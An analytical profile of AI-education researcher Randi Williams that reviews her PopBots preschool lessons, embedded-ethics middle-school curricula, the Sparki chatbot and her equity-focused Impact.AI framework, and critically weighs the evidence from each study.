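# Randi Williams on AI literacy, equity and ethics in K-12 education

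## Who is Randi Williams, and why does she want children to learn how AI works?

Randi Williams is an American researcher in AI education. She designs lessons, software and robots that teach children how artificial intelligence works, and she studies how they understand it. Most of her work concerns K-12 education, the US term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school (roughly ages 5 to 18), though she began with preschoolers. Her goal is AI literacy, which is the knowledge, skills and attitudes people need to understand, question, use and help shape AI.

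Williams earned a degree in computer engineering at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) in 2016. She then joined the Personal Robots group at the MIT Media Lab, which builds robots that respond to people socially, and earned a master's degree in 2018 and a doctorate in 2024, according to MIT Media Lab's *Randi Williams*. Later in 2024 she worked at the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that uses art and research to press for fairer AI. By April 2025 she was Research Director at Day of AI, a non-profit that grew out of MIT's RAISE initiative and offers free AI lessons and teacher training, according to UMBC's *Keynote Speaker 2025* (2025). In the slides for her UMBC keynote, *Building the Next Generation of Responsible AI Creators* (2025), she invited graduate students to join her at Carnegie Mellon University in fall 2026. But *The Myth of the Digital Native*, Williams's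 account of a TED talk she gave on May 14, 2026, still lists her as Day of AI's Research Lead, so if she has moved, she did so after that.

US educators have drawn up a list of what children should know about AI, called the Five Big Ideas in AI. The slides for Williams, Park and Breazeal's *A is for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) list them as machine perception, knowledge and reasoning, machine learning, human-AI interaction, and AI and society. A smart speaker illustrates all five. It turns sound into words, looks up and combines facts, is trained on many examples of recorded speech, answers in a friendly voice, and puts a company's microphone in the kitchen. Williams later began teaching AI and society within the technical lessons, an approach called embedded ethics.

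### Her reasons

Williams has argued for AI literacy in interviews, the keynote and the TED talk. Her reasons rest on quite different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

One reason Williams wants children to learn how AI works is that they already use it before they can read. In *How a Puzzle-Loving Kid Became an Expert in AI and Robotics*, a 2024 interview on the podcast AI for Kids, she recalled that as a child she had to read, write and type before she could search the internet. Later she met four-year-olds who just asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Williams criticizes the "digital native" myth, in which adults often mistake this ease for understanding. She argues that children are more prone than adults to treat objects as living beings, and that smart toys imitate friendliness so well that children come to trust the toys more than themselves.

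Williams began the TED talk by comparing AI to radio, according to Recall's *How to Raise Kids Who Question AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the video. In her account, radio became popular in the 1940s once manufacturers hid the components in smooth Bakelite cases, and listeners lost sight of the mechanism. The analogy can also be used against her, since generations of listeners did perfectly well without knowing what was in the case. Her argument has to rest on how AI differs from radio, which never answered a child's question or passed for a best friend. It is therefore strongest for machines that talk. It also supports lessons on algorithms less directly than it supports the fairly modest lesson that the device is not a person and can be wrong.

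Williams also told AI for Kids that people who buy, build or use AI need to know what is going on in order to decide well. At the keynote, she asked who in the audience had used a generative AI tool and who understood how one works, then had the audience complete a sentence one word at a time to show how a chatbot composes its reply. But different decisions call for different knowledge. A parent choosing a smart toy gains more from knowing that its maker earns money from subscriptions or advertising, a point Recall also lists from the talk, than from knowing how the toy recognises speech. Williams can answer that she never meant only the algorithm. In AVID Open Access' *Day of AI, with Randi Williams* (2023), a podcast for teachers, she wanted people to ask why designers build these technologies as they do and how others then use them.

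Williams also briefly raised jobs in the keynote, showing a line credited to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson to the effect that the threat to a worker is another person who knows how to use AI. This is the weakest of her reasons, because the line is about using AI, and someone can use a chatbot well without knowing how it generates its answers. The line is also a forecast, and a child who is five in 2026 will not look for a first job until about 2040.

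In the AI for Kids interview, Williams called creativity the best reason of all for children to learn how AI works. Her example was a preschooler who spoke three languages, built a robot with three heads and taught it to speak several languages too. Her conviction goes back to her schooldays. In *PopBots*, a post on the Media Lab's site, she described how exciting it was to get a ball to bounce around a screen in a tenth-grade programming class and see at once how many things she could change. She also complained that most robotics kits are about mazes and cars, which leaves out children who would rather design a character. To answer a sceptic who says that paint and cardboard foster creativity too, she would have to argue that AI gives children materials that paint does not, such as a machine that listens and speaks, and that children who only use such machines never discover this.

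Her last argument, a political one, is that the people AI affects should help decide what it becomes. At present, she told AVID Open Access, "few people are involved in the imagination of what it could be". Her standard illustration is Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. A face-detection program could not find Buolamwini's dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, because its developers had used too few faces like hers. Buolamwini researched the failure and took her findings to companies and governments. The case shows why it matters who builds and tests a system. It is a less straightforward argument for teaching every child, because Buolamwini was a trained computer scientist, and teaching everyone a little about AI does not by itself give anyone a say in what a company does.

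In the 2025 keynote, Williams summarized her position in three points. AI literacy prepares people to use technology meaningfully, both to express themselves and to act. AI reaches its full potential when people from many disciplines develop it together for everyone's benefit. A true leader in AI embraces its possibilities while admitting its limits. For the third point, she showed a self-portrait made with an image generator, then described how the artist Bisa Butler, who as a child had no black crayon for her own portrait, spent hours mixing black from about ten other crayons.

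### The children who talked to Alexa

The case began with a small study in 2017. Williams and Stefania Druga, then a research assistant in another Media Lab group, wanted to know how children perceive machines that talk. In *Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?* (2017), Druga, Breazeal and colleagues reported that 26 children aged 3 to 10 played with some of four agents: Alexa, Google Home, a small wheeled robot called Cozmo and a chatbot called Julie. The children spent 15 minutes with one agent and then moved on to another. After each session they answered ten questions through a game in which two cartoon monsters gave opposite opinions and the child put a sticker nearer to the one who seemed right. The researchers also interviewed five of the children.

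All the older children (ages 6 to 10) who rated Alexa thought it was smarter than they were, and 43% of those who rated Google Home thought the same of it. Only 20% of the 3- and 4-year-olds thought Alexa was smarter. Each group at a station had only four or five children, so these percentages are less reliable than they look, and the children's reasons are more informative. Druga and Williams wrote in *Kids, AI devices, and intelligent toys* that older children considered the devices intelligent because the devices had access to more information. This surprised the two researchers, given how little the devices could do.

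Some children tested the speakers quite methodically. A seven-year-old who knew a lot about sloths asked both Alexa and Google Home about them. Only Google Home had an answer, so she ranked it a little higher. Other children, when one Alexa failed them, suggested asking "the other Alexa", as though each speaker had its own mind. Williams's 2019 slides combine these two observations, which are separate in the original paper, into a single story, marked as a paraphrase, about a girl who takes her sloth question to a second Alexa. Williams told the combined version again in the TED talk.

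The study established that children hold mistaken ideas about these devices, but it did not test whether lessons would correct them. Druga and colleagues' 2017 recommendations were for manufacturers. They proposed that a device should ask clarifying questions and tell a child whether it has failed to understand or lacks the information. The evidence therefore supports improving the products at least as strongly as it supports school lessons. In *How smart are the smart toys?* (2018), a follow-up with 30 pairs of children and parents, Druga, Williams and colleagues found that parents' views also strongly affected what children believed.

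Williams chose the educational approach. In 2017 she was already building a kit for preschoolers to program their own robots, and she and Druga expected that children who programmed robots would judge them differently.

### PopBots: three lessons for preschoolers

The kit became PopBots, short for Preschool-Oriented Programming. A smartphone is the robot's face and brain, and the child builds its body from LEGO. The child programs the robot on a tablet by snapping together blocks labeled with pictures, since many users cannot read. The robot explains its reasoning aloud as it goes. Williams, Park and colleagues (2019) described three lessons in *PopBots*.

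**Rock-paper-scissors** introduces knowledge-based systems, which are programs that store rules and act on them. The child enters the three rules of the game, the robot reads them back, and the two play. The robot also keeps a table of which move tends to follow the child's last three moves. If one move seems more likely than one in three, the robot announces its prediction and plays the move that beats it. Otherwise it says that it is guessing. Children may also enter false rules. In the TED talk, according to Recall, Williams described a child who was frustrated at losing, taught the robot the wrong rules and then won every game. Williams used this to talk about where a machine's rules come from.

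**Sorting food** introduces supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Williams starts by asking children how they would teach a robot to eat healthily. They usually propose telling it about every food, and soon see how long that would take. So they label a few foods as healthy or unhealthy by dragging pictures into boxes, and ask the robot to guess the rest. For each of 20 foods, the robot has data on colour, food group, and calories and sugar per 100 grams. It finds the labelled foods most similar to the new one and copies their label, a method called k-nearest neighbours. It uses the three closest matches, or only the closest one while the child has labelled three foods or fewer. In the version Williams gave AI for Kids, the child says that blueberries are delicious, and the robot infers that bananas must be delicious too, because both are fruits.

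Then the children try to confuse the robot, for example by swapping the labels or by showing it only red and yellow foods and no blue ones. The robot makes mistakes and cannot detect them. Williams wants children to learn that an AI system depends on what people have taught it, so when Alexa keeps failing at something, the likely cause is a gap in the teaching.

**Remixing music** is a far simpler example of generative AI than today's chatbots and image generators. The child decides which tempo and which direction of melody, rising or falling, go with an emotion such as happiness, then plays a tune. The robot plays back an altered version. It splits long notes into short ones to speed the music up and inserts new notes in the middle, so A B A B might become A B E C E A B. Williams and her co-authors wanted children to see that a robot can be creative in its own way.

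### What the children learned

In spring 2018 the team tried the lessons with 80 children in five classrooms at four Boston-area schools. Each lesson took 10 to 15 minutes. Right afterwards, a researcher read out three or four multiple-choice questions, which each child answered alone. Williams, Park and Breazeal reported in *A is for Artificial Intelligence* that the median score over all ten questions was 70%.

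That sounds high, but every question offered only two or three answers, so a child who guessed throughout would get about 45% right. Set against guessing, the three lessons come apart:

| Lesson | Average score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors (4 questions) | 71.8% | 42% |
| Sorting food (3 questions) | 71.5% | 44% |
| Remixing music (3 questions) | 51.5% | 50% |

The music lesson taught almost nothing that the test could detect. On one question, only 14% correctly answered that the remix must keep some of the original notes, when guessing would have produced about 50%. Williams and colleagues conceded that the activity had most likely taught the opposite.

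In the food lesson, the researchers asked the children to imagine labelling ice cream healthy and bananas unhealthy, and then to say where the robot would put corn. The right answer is "unhealthy", because corn resembles bananas more than ice cream. To answer correctly, a child has to set aside what she knows about corn and reason from the robot's bad data, and 85.5% did. Only 45% could say what happens when the robot has been taught only healthy foods and is then shown chocolate. It calls the chocolate healthy because it has no other label to give. Older children did worse on this question than younger ones. The kindergartners (5 to 6) had tended to teach the robot every food they could before testing it, while the younger pre-kindergarten classes kept trying different small sets and were more likely to come across the effect.

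Williams concluded from patterns like this that how thoroughly children explored mattered more than how old they were. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The children worked in changing groups, so the team had to average the tablet records by school before comparing them with test scores, which left only a handful of data points. Other influences could also easily outweigh the effect of the AI lesson. When asked which food the robot would find most like a tomato, most of one class chose the banana over the strawberry, and one child explained that tomatoes and bananas both have their seeds on the inside. The researchers suspected that an earlier lesson about fruit had influenced the children's answers.

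### What they came to think of robots

The team also asked about robots before and after the lessons. The share of children who thought robots can learn rose from 66% to 75%, and fewer said that robots always follow rules. On other questions, children who had been undecided tended to form opinions, but they did not all agree. After the lessons, 80% of the pre-kindergarten children said robots were more like toys than people, compared with 15% of the kindergartners. More than half of the pre-kindergarten children also thought robots were smarter than they were.

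Among the quarter of children who scored highest on the AI questions, 73% saw robots as more like people than toys. In the lowest quarter, 53% saw them as toys and 58% thought robots less smart than themselves. In 2019 Williams and her co-authors presented this as a success, concluding on their slides that learning about AI had led children to relate to technology as an "intellectual other". The result is awkward for the argument she was making by 2026, when she warned of children who imagine a little lady inside the speaker and wanted lessons to help them see the device for what it is.

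The two positions can be partly reconciled. A child can believe a machine thinks without considering it a friend, and Williams reported that children came to see the robot as having a mind but no motives of its own. Age may also explain part of the pattern, since the kindergartners both scored higher and were less inclined to call robots toys. PopBots also taught through a robot that had a face and talked about what it thought, which may have encouraged children to treat it as a person. Still, these results don't support the hope that understanding AI makes young children less inclined to humanise it, and if anything they suggest the opposite.

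### How far the result reaches

Williams has said that when adults tell her AI is too hard to learn, she likes to cite PopBots and reply that she has taught AI to four-year-olds. This is a fair reply to the belief that only specialists can understand any of it, but most of the 80 children were five or six. Only ten were four, and they averaged 59.3%.

The team also didn't give the AI questions to the children before the lessons, or to a comparison group that had no lessons. Some children could surely have answered a few without any teaching. In one question, the robot expects Sally to play paper, and the children had to say what it should play to beat her. Only 55% of the children had passed a standard test of reasoning about other minds before the lessons, so Williams and colleagues took the 76.6% score on this question as a sign that the lessons had improved that ability. But the children's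 knowledge that scissors beat paper explains the score just as well.

The choice of topics matters more. In pilot sessions the team also tried deep learning, the method behind modern speech recognition and chatbots, but kept the three topics that children grasped most easily. A robot that compares 20 foods can explain every step it takes, which Alexa cannot do. It is not known whether children apply what they learn from the robot to Alexa, and earlier research gives some reason to doubt that they do. Levy and Mioduser, whose work Williams and her colleagues cite, found that kindergartners who had programmed a robot described its behaviour in mechanical terms, but the same children went back to talking about what the machine wanted when they were shown robots they had not programmed.

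The study shows that many children of about five can predict what a simple, talkative classifier will do, minutes after a researcher has taught them. It did not test whether they trusted Alexa any less at home afterwards, which the argument from early use requires. The lessons did not yet cover bias and fairness. In 2019 Williams and her co-authors listed the ethical design of AI among the things they still hoped to teach.

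## Why does she teach ethics inside the technical lessons?

Williams took up bias and fairness in the middle school curricula (roughly ages 11 to 14) that she and her MIT colleagues built after PopBots. She teaches these topics alongside how AI systems work because a system's unfairness often comes from the way people built it. For example, a classifier learns from labelled examples and tends to do worst on whatever those examples leave out. Students who understand this can work out whom a system will serve badly and what might fix it. If they studied fairness and classifiers in separate courses, they would have to connect the two on their own and might never do so.

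Williams's usual example is the software that found Joy Buolamwini's face only when she wore a white mask. On AI for Kids, Williams said Buolamwini was building the Aspire Mirror, which was meant to find the viewer's face and lay an inspiring image over it, such as a lion for courage. Williams moved directly from the insult to its cause in the training data. She gave her young listeners a similar explanation for early smart speakers, which struggled with women's voices because people with deep voices had tested them.

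The mirror example suits her argument unusually well, because the harm's cause and remedy are both in the data. But a face recogniser that works equally well on everyone can still help a government track people, and better software makes fake videos more damaging. For harms like these, students need to think about who uses a system and why, and knowing how developers trained it helps less.

### The evidence she started from

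Williams, Ali and colleagues wrote in *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (2022) that students think about technology more holistically when ethics runs through a computing course than when it comes at the end or in a separate course. They cited a five-week university course on designing software around its users, taught by Skirpan, Beard and colleagues and described in *Ethics Education in Context* (2018). In one workshop, the 31 students invented a formula to turn a Facebook profile into a "wealth index", then looked for biases in it and ways to cheat it. After a privacy lawyer's lecture on European data law, students spent an hour checking their own designs against that law.

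Before and after the course, 30 students said what they would ask an employer who wanted them to design a photo-sorting app. The number who raised an ethical issue rose from 10 to 19. When asked who might be harmed by an app that shares the locations of house parties, 19 mentioned privacy or social effects, up from 9. The photo-app result is more telling because that question did not mention harm.

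But this course did not test the claim that Williams and her co-authors cited it to support. No students studied the ethics separately or at the end of the course, and Skirpan and colleagues wrote that they had not designed a controlled experiment. The scoring was also generous, since any mention of privacy or consent counted.

Later university studies support a more modest claim about motivation. *Socially Responsible Computing in an Introductory Course* (2024) reports that students in an introductory Java course found technical assignments more motivating when instructors included social questions in them. In *This Applies to the Real World*, Jarzemsky, Paup and Fiesler (2023) heard from student focus groups about both benefits and drawbacks of this approach, and built a bank of assignment ideas from the technology controversies that affected those students most.

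### Three curricula

Each of the three middle-school curricula starts from something students might already enjoy.

In **Creative AI**, a unit about art, students learn about generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two neural networks: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The generator uses that feedback to improve. Students try GAN tools, including one that produces photographs of people who do not exist, and list the benefits and harms of each. They also study deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and videos.

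In **Dancing with AI**, which is about movement, students train classifiers to recognise images or body poses, then use them in programs built from visual blocks, as in PopBots. The choice of model can be ethical as well as technical, because a pose model keeps only the position of the joints and so reveals less about a person than a model that uses the whole picture. Williams and her colleagues hoped students would notice this, but privacy was not among the themes they listed from ten students' worksheets.

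In *How to Train Your Robot*, students build a robot companion that uses text or image classifiers to help or entertain someone. It began as an extension of an earlier MIT course on AI and ethics, and Massachusetts public schools piloted it in 2019, according to the MIT Media Lab.

### A lesson on word analogies

The third day of How to Train Your Robot has perhaps the best example of embedded ethics in any of the curricula. Students first spend 20 minutes on k-nearest neighbours, which PopBots used to sort food. Here they use it to sort text, so the program has to measure how similar two pieces of text are.

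Word embeddings offer a way to do that. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program works out from the words that tend to appear near it in a huge body of text. Words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of numbers per word, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose they stand for royalty, medicine and gender:

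| Word | Royalty | Medicine | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| king | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| nurse | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To complete "man is to king as woman is to...", the program takes the numbers for king, subtracts those for man and adds those for woman. The result is (1, 0, −1), which is queen, though nobody entered a rule about queens. But starting from doctor instead of king gives (0, 1, −1), which is nurse. Neither job is male or female by definition, so a fair embedding would have a zero in the gender column for both. The program learned to associate these jobs with gender from people's writing.

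Students spend 25 minutes exploring a real embedding on an interactive chart, looking for gender, age and class biases and considering how to reduce their effects. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "young" and "old", or with "rich" and "poor", makes the same sum test for age or class bias. Students then have 45 minutes to train their own text classifiers and use them to control robots.

The lesson also shows that adding missing examples, as the mirror story might suggest, doesn't always cure bias. A student can choose her examples fairly and still get an unfair classifier if it relies on an embedding that someone else trained on prejudiced text. It would be hard to teach this in an ethics class that never explained embeddings. Williams and her colleagues did not report what students learned from the activity.

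### The ethical matrix

For their final projects, students fill in an ethical matrix, a table that matches the people a design affects with the things they care about. They practise in groups by redesigning Amazon's Echo speaker for classrooms. A teacher might want it to answer questions while a parent worries about what it records, so the group has to decide which features serve whom.

The matrix can change a design. During the pandemic, one 12-year-old built a program that judged whether a face mask was safe. The student listed ease of use and the safety of others in the matrix, and realised that health workers and ordinary people would weigh these differently. The program therefore rated the same mask "Best" or just "Good" depending on who was wearing it.

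Students found it harder to empathize with strangers. Another student designed a project to feed homeless people but struggled to imagine their concerns. Williams and colleagues suggested giving students more time and a chance to talk to the people they were designing for.

### What students learned in summer 2020

The team tested all three curricula in online workshops in summer 2020. The 78 students came from eight states and were 12 years old on average. Each workshop ran Monday to Friday for two to two and a half hours a day, and 11 middle-school teachers helped teach. Six of the ten schools were Title 1 schools, which get federal aid because many of their students come from low-income households. But the teachers had picked the students, and of the 35 students who were asked and answered whether they had friends or family who worked with computers or technology, 74% did.

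Students in Dancing with AI were very good at spotting a biased dataset. All 18 who answered knew that a program that recognises only red apples must have learned from red apples. When asked about a program that labelled men as doctors and women as nurses, 17 of 18 attributed the problem to a lack of female doctors and male nurses in its data. The instructors had just worked through a similar example with marshmallows, which probably helped.

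Students found it harder to predict what a biased program would do next. They were asked how a candy sorter would classify a new pink M&M if its trainer liked green ones and had labelled the others "not yummy". Nine of 14 correctly said "not yummy". Three thought the sorter wouldn't have enough information to decide, though a classifier like this one always picks a label. Many of the PopBots children had trouble with the same point in the question about chocolate.

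When asked why the doctor-nurse program might be harmful, six students called it sexist and two said it was inaccurate. Only two mentioned that such a bias can go unnoticed in a larger system and lead to unfair treatment.

The results for Creative AI were mixed. Before the workshop, 41% of 17 students knew what a generator does after the discriminator rejects its picture of a cloud, and afterwards 71% did. But only 4 of 11 agreed at the end that the two networks compete, up from 2. This may be because the curriculum compared the networks to an art student and a teacher, who do not usually compete.

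Students also learned techniques for spotting deepfakes, and took the same quiz before and after. Their average score went from 53.4 to 53.6. Yet one 12-year-old reported that the main thing she had learned was how to tell whether a video is a deepfake, although she also found the exercise really hard. What students write afterwards can therefore be misleading as a way to judge such lessons.

Two researchers then scored the final projects on a four-point scale. The figures below show how many met or exceeded expectations, out of those the researchers could score.

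| Skill | Dancing with AI | How to Train Your Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable problem | 8 of 11 | 21 of 23 |
| Identifying training data | 5 of 5 | 11 of 14 |
| Identifying testing data | not scored | 8 of 11 |
| Naming stakeholders | counts inconsistent | 20 of 20 |
| Naming stakeholders' values | 6 of 9 | not scored |
| Identifying risks | not scored | 12 of 16 |
| Planning how users give feedback | not scored | 11 of 16 |
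| Writing a working program | 7 of 10 | 9 of 13 |
| Building a working model | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Williams and her colleagues wrote that almost all the How to Train Your Robot students met expectations in programming and model construction, but this overstates the counts of 9 of 13 and 3 of 5. The perfect score for naming stakeholders also warrants some caution. On an earlier test about a smart toaster, most students named the customers and the company, and all ten answers mentioned money, but only three included suppliers, shippers or investors. In Dancing with AI, several students copied values from the example they were given.

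One project shows that students can learn about bias and still build it into their own work. A student trained a program to classify foods as safe or unsafe for dogs, using 27 examples of safe foods and 14 of unsafe ones, so it tended to classify foods as safe. The course had taught students to look for this kind of flaw, which in this case could have led someone to poison a dog.

No comparison group took the same lessons without the ethics, or with the ethics taught separately, so the study cannot show that embedding ethics works better than a separate lesson, or that it does not reduce technical learning. It also cannot show that the workshops caused the improvement on the cloud question, because students may do better on a question the second time they see it. Most of the ethics tasks had no earlier scores, so some students may have been able to recognise a sexist program before the workshops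 began. Williams and her colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small, their tests unvalidated and their students possibly more motivated than most. Even so, they treated the students' reflections as a demonstration that embedding ethics is effective, which the study's design does not support.

### Sparki, a chatbot that looks for problems

Students seldom raise objections to their own ideas. Williams told AI for Kids that when she asked students how a project might go wrong, they would answer that "there are no ways it could go wrong". Teachers wanted students to practise thinking critically about their own projects, but could not hold 30 separate conversations in one class.

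Williams therefore built Sparki, a chatbot on top of OpenAI's GPT models that helps students with code and discusses a project's goals, stakeholders and possible effects. When one student planned a robot to deliver snacks around the house, the chatbot asked what would happen if the owner stopped getting enough exercise, or if a soda spilled on the robot. Williams says such objections made students more creative, because they now wanted a waterproof robot with a cup holder. Georgia Tech's *IC Spring Seminar Series with Guest Speaker Randi Williams* describes Sparki and LevelUp, a tool that analyses students' code automatically, as ways to encourage good programming and ethical thinking at the same time.

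Adding a cup holder to prevent spilled soda solves an engineering problem, though, and doesn't make the robot fairer. It is also unclear whether students who get their objections from a chatbot learn to raise them on their own. Williams's anecdote about the snack robot describes better designs, but not what those students did on their next project without Sparki.

A group of students from rural Georgia had a different complaint. They found the chatbot fairly helpful but wished it knew more about their lives, so that it could argue with them about that. Williams accepted the criticism and called it a case of algorithmic bias, since models like ChatGPT learn from sites such as Wikipedia, Quora and Reddit. The safeguards she listed in *Sparki* include a vetted knowledge base, warnings about generated answers and private information, and a limit to short exchanges on programming and AI, but none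 of these gives the chatbot any knowledge of a student's town. Still, the students had noticed whom a system's data left out, which is what Williams wanted them to learn.

### Does ethics take time from technical skill?

Teaching ethics takes time that a teacher with only a week for AI might reasonably want to spend on building things. In How to Train Your Robot, four activities on ethics or bias take two of about 11 scheduled hours. One of the four, the word-analogy lesson, also teaches a good deal about language technology. Skirpan and colleagues noticed no drop in grades or project quality compared with earlier versions of their course, but they raised social issues whose technical side they had no time to explain.

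Computing teachers also have little time to redesign courses and have rarely studied ethics formally, according to the Tang Institute at Phillips Academy, a private high school in Massachusetts. The institute recommended adding small moments of ethical inquiry to existing lessons. Kafai and Ottina proposed algorithm auditing, in which students test an AI system for problems such as bias. They argued that high schools could add it fairly easily because it doesn't require advanced coding.

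A trial of a newer MIT curriculum, Responsible AI for Computational Action (RAICA), suggests that when ethics is taught matters as much as how many hours it gets. RAICA is a project-based curriculum for middle and high schools, developed by a team that includes Cynthia Breazeal, Williams's doctoral adviser. In *Advancing Research on Equitable AI Education Through a Focus on Implementation*, Bosch, Gustafson-Quiett and colleagues (2025) followed 12 educators and about 282 students at nine sites in four countries through an eight-part computer vision module that should take 12 to 15 hours. All nine sites completed the first three parts, but only five completed all eight.

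Data bias comes in the second part, within the lesson on image classification, so every site reached it. Most of the work on stakeholders, values and social impact comes in the last four parts, which three sites never reached. This is a practical argument for Williams's approach, because a class that runs out of time misses whatever the curriculum left until the end. The argument covers only what schools have time to teach, not how well students learn it.

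### Does spotting harms change what students do?

In her dissertation, *Impact.AI*, Williams (2024) set out to help students become "conscious consumers, ethical engineers, and informed advocates". These goals describe how people behave, and a student can fill in a matrix perfectly and then ignore it. The same gap between classroom exercises and behaviour exists across the wider field. Gallagher (2026), in *Raising Thoughtful Kids in an AI World*, reported on a review of 30 studies that calls for children to "question, critique, and transform" AI systems, and transforming a system requires far more than criticising one.

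*Ethical Thinking* (Stump, Kang and colleagues, 2025) summarises some researchers' objection that discussing cases and dilemmas leaves students with a shallow understanding. These researchers think students should tinker with AI, build projects and reflect on them. Their criticism supports Williams's approach, because her students build things. RAICA takes the same approach and returns to ethics repeatedly. In its module on social robots, students discuss benefits and harms while they learn about face recognition, and stakeholders while they learn how machines detect emotion. They discuss both again when they design a robot. Teachers do not tell them which ethical position to hold.

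RAICA's designers also changed the order of the work. In early tests, students struggled when they had to start by empathising with other people, and were more engaged when they were using the tools. Students now play with a tool first, then choose a problem they care about themselves, and only then consider whom their project might affect. This may avoid the difficulty Williams's student had with the homeless project. But it gives students less practice in starting from a stranger's needs, and Stump and colleagues themselves argue that AI makes it important to think about people one will never meet.

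They found that RAICA students took an active part in the ethics activities and developed an understanding of stakeholders, benefits and harms. They also cautioned that researchers had not properly validated the existing ways of measuring children's ethical thinking about AI, including the ethical matrix. Even a better test of reasoning would not show how students behave. To test that, researchers could set students a building task with no ethics worksheet and count how many still check their data for gaps. The 2020 workshops included no such task, though the dog-food project came closest.

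## What does she think fairness to excluded students requires?

Many of the students Williams most wants to help lack confidence or attend poorly equipped schools. She makes three separate claims about equity: every school should be able to afford AI lessons, the lessons should draw on the lives and build the confidence of students whom computing has tended to exclude, and a more diverse workforce would build less harmful AI. Someone can accept the first two, which concern what schools owe their students, and still doubt the third, which is a prediction about the technology industry.

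### Lessons a school can afford

In a short 2021 paper from the MIT Media Lab, Williams observed that most K-12 AI teaching happened in extracurricular clubs or at schools already strong in science and technology. She wrote How to Train Your Robot for ordinary classes at schools with limited resources. Low barriers to access became one of the three design principles behind her middle school curricula, along with embedded ethics and active learning, in which students do a hands-on activity and then reflect on it.

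The robot costs about $40. It has two motors, a distance sensor, lights and a buzzer, and it connects by Bluetooth to the browser on a cheap laptop. In the 2020 workshops, the team mailed students robots to keep.

The free software probably matters more, since a class can do most of the course without a robot. Students train image classifiers in Google's Teachable Machine and text classifiers in MIT's version of Scratch. Both run in a browser with no installation or account, and neither sends students' data to outside servers. The team's first version used another free tool, but it required teachers to register for an IBM developer account and limited how many models students could make.

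For *Teacher Perspectives on How To Train Your Robot*, Williams, Kaputsos and Breazeal (2021) interviewed teachers about both versions. Three had taught the first version in their own classrooms, one at a Title 1 school in a city and two at a rural school with fewer than 100 students. The city teacher said, "The robot was the biggest issue." The team then replaced its hand-built robots with commercial ones and simplified the setup. Seven more teachers helped teach the second version online in summer 2020, six of them from Title 1 schools. They liked the new robots, and six of the seven used some of the activities with their own students that fall.

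Some barriers remained. Teachers said that if robots cost too much, they would have more students share each one or leave the robots out. At $40 apiece, robots for a class of 30 cost $1,200 if each student gets one, or $400 if three students share. Some homes had unreliable internet. The team had translated the software into Spanish, but not the cultural comparisons that the lessons relied on. Time was also short. Students who struggled did so mostly with programming, and teachers wanted a longer course or some Scratch lessons beforehand.

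These teachers had also volunteered through a mailing list, and they got help that most schools would not. The team paid them $500 each, and researchers taught alongside them and spent an hour after every class preparing them for the next. A school that downloads the free materials gets none of this help, which may be one reason only about 50 teachers used the course in four years, by Williams's count.

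Her next curriculum, AI for Wellbeing, relied on a much less accessible robot. The team mailed each student a Jibo, a talking home robot that has become a research tool. Other teachers must ask for one or use the free on-screen version, according to the Personal Robots Group's *Dr. R.O. Bott will see you now*. The 2021 interview study had cited research showing that virtual objects are imperfect substitutes for physical ones.

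### Lessons that start from students' lives

In *Dr. R.O. Bott Will See You Now*, Williams, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2024) noted that more than half of US high schools offer computer science, but that students from marginalized groups benefit from it less often than their peers. The researchers turned to culturally responsive computing, which builds lessons on students' cultures, experience and awareness of injustice.

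*Critiquing Computing Artifacts through Programming Satirical Python Scripts* (2023) lists five principles that Scott, Sheridan and Clark set out for this approach. All students are capable of digital innovation. The setting should help them use technology to change things. Learning about their own overlapping social identities helps them to innovate. Technology should give them a way to explore and express those identities. Finally, educators should judge success by who creates technology, for whom and for what purpose.

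Many students in AI for Wellbeing said that chatbots had trouble with their accents, or that they wanted to speak to chatbots in other languages. A teacher could, for example, start a lesson on speech recognition with those complaints and ask what recordings the system must have learned from. Students who often have to repeat themselves to a chatbot would then have useful evidence about how it works.

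A teacher might make the mistake of guessing what matters to students from their race or neighborhood. Williams has warned against a similar mistake in designing tools for teachers. She told AI for Kids that many people assume they know what teachers need because they were once students, whereas she asks the teachers. Teachers could likewise ask students about their cultures.

Confidence also depends on who is teaching. In the 2021 interviews, teachers said that having a mostly female staff and two researchers who were women of color had helped students feel they belonged. This was the teachers' impression, and they had not measured it.

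### The Impact.AI framework

In her dissertation, Williams turns these ideas into an AI literacy framework called Impact.AI. It is meant to help students become technosocial change agents, people who see themselves as able to use technology for fairer social change. Williams and colleagues borrowed Impact.AI's three-part structure from Brennan and Resnick's earlier framework for computational thinking.

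| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Concepts | Background knowledge about AI, the Five Big Ideas, and related topics from subjects such as biology and mathematics |
| Practices | Constructing AI, analyzing it and communicating about it |
| Perspectives on responsible use | Digital literacy, critical digital literacy, digital citizenship |
| Perspectives on identity | Self-efficacy (confidence in one's own skills), identity and expression, activism and community |

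The Five Big Ideas set out what students should know. Impact.AI keeps all five and adds what students should be able to do and how they should see themselves. A student who has learned the Big Ideas can explain how a classifier learns. Under Impact.AI, she should also be able to build one, work out whom it serves badly and explain the problem to other people, and she should believe that someone like her can do such things. When Williams and her colleagues reviewed other AI curricula, they found that most emphasized constructing and neglected analyzing and communicating.

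The six perspectives are the most distinctive part of the framework and the hardest to assess. A teacher can test a student's program by running it, but can learn about the student's sense of identity only by asking her or watching what she does over a long time.

In the dissertation, Williams named three roles that the framework should prepare students for. A conscious consumer knows enough about an AI product to decide whether and how to use it. An ethical engineer designs AI to do more good and less harm. An informed advocate can speak up about systems that other people built. Every student will be a consumer and few will be engineers, but people who never write a program can still be advocates. Yet AI for Wellbeing gave students the least practice in advocacy. They programmed in most of its units, and none of its nine activities had them take a concern to anyone outside the workshop.

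### A translator robot and three questions

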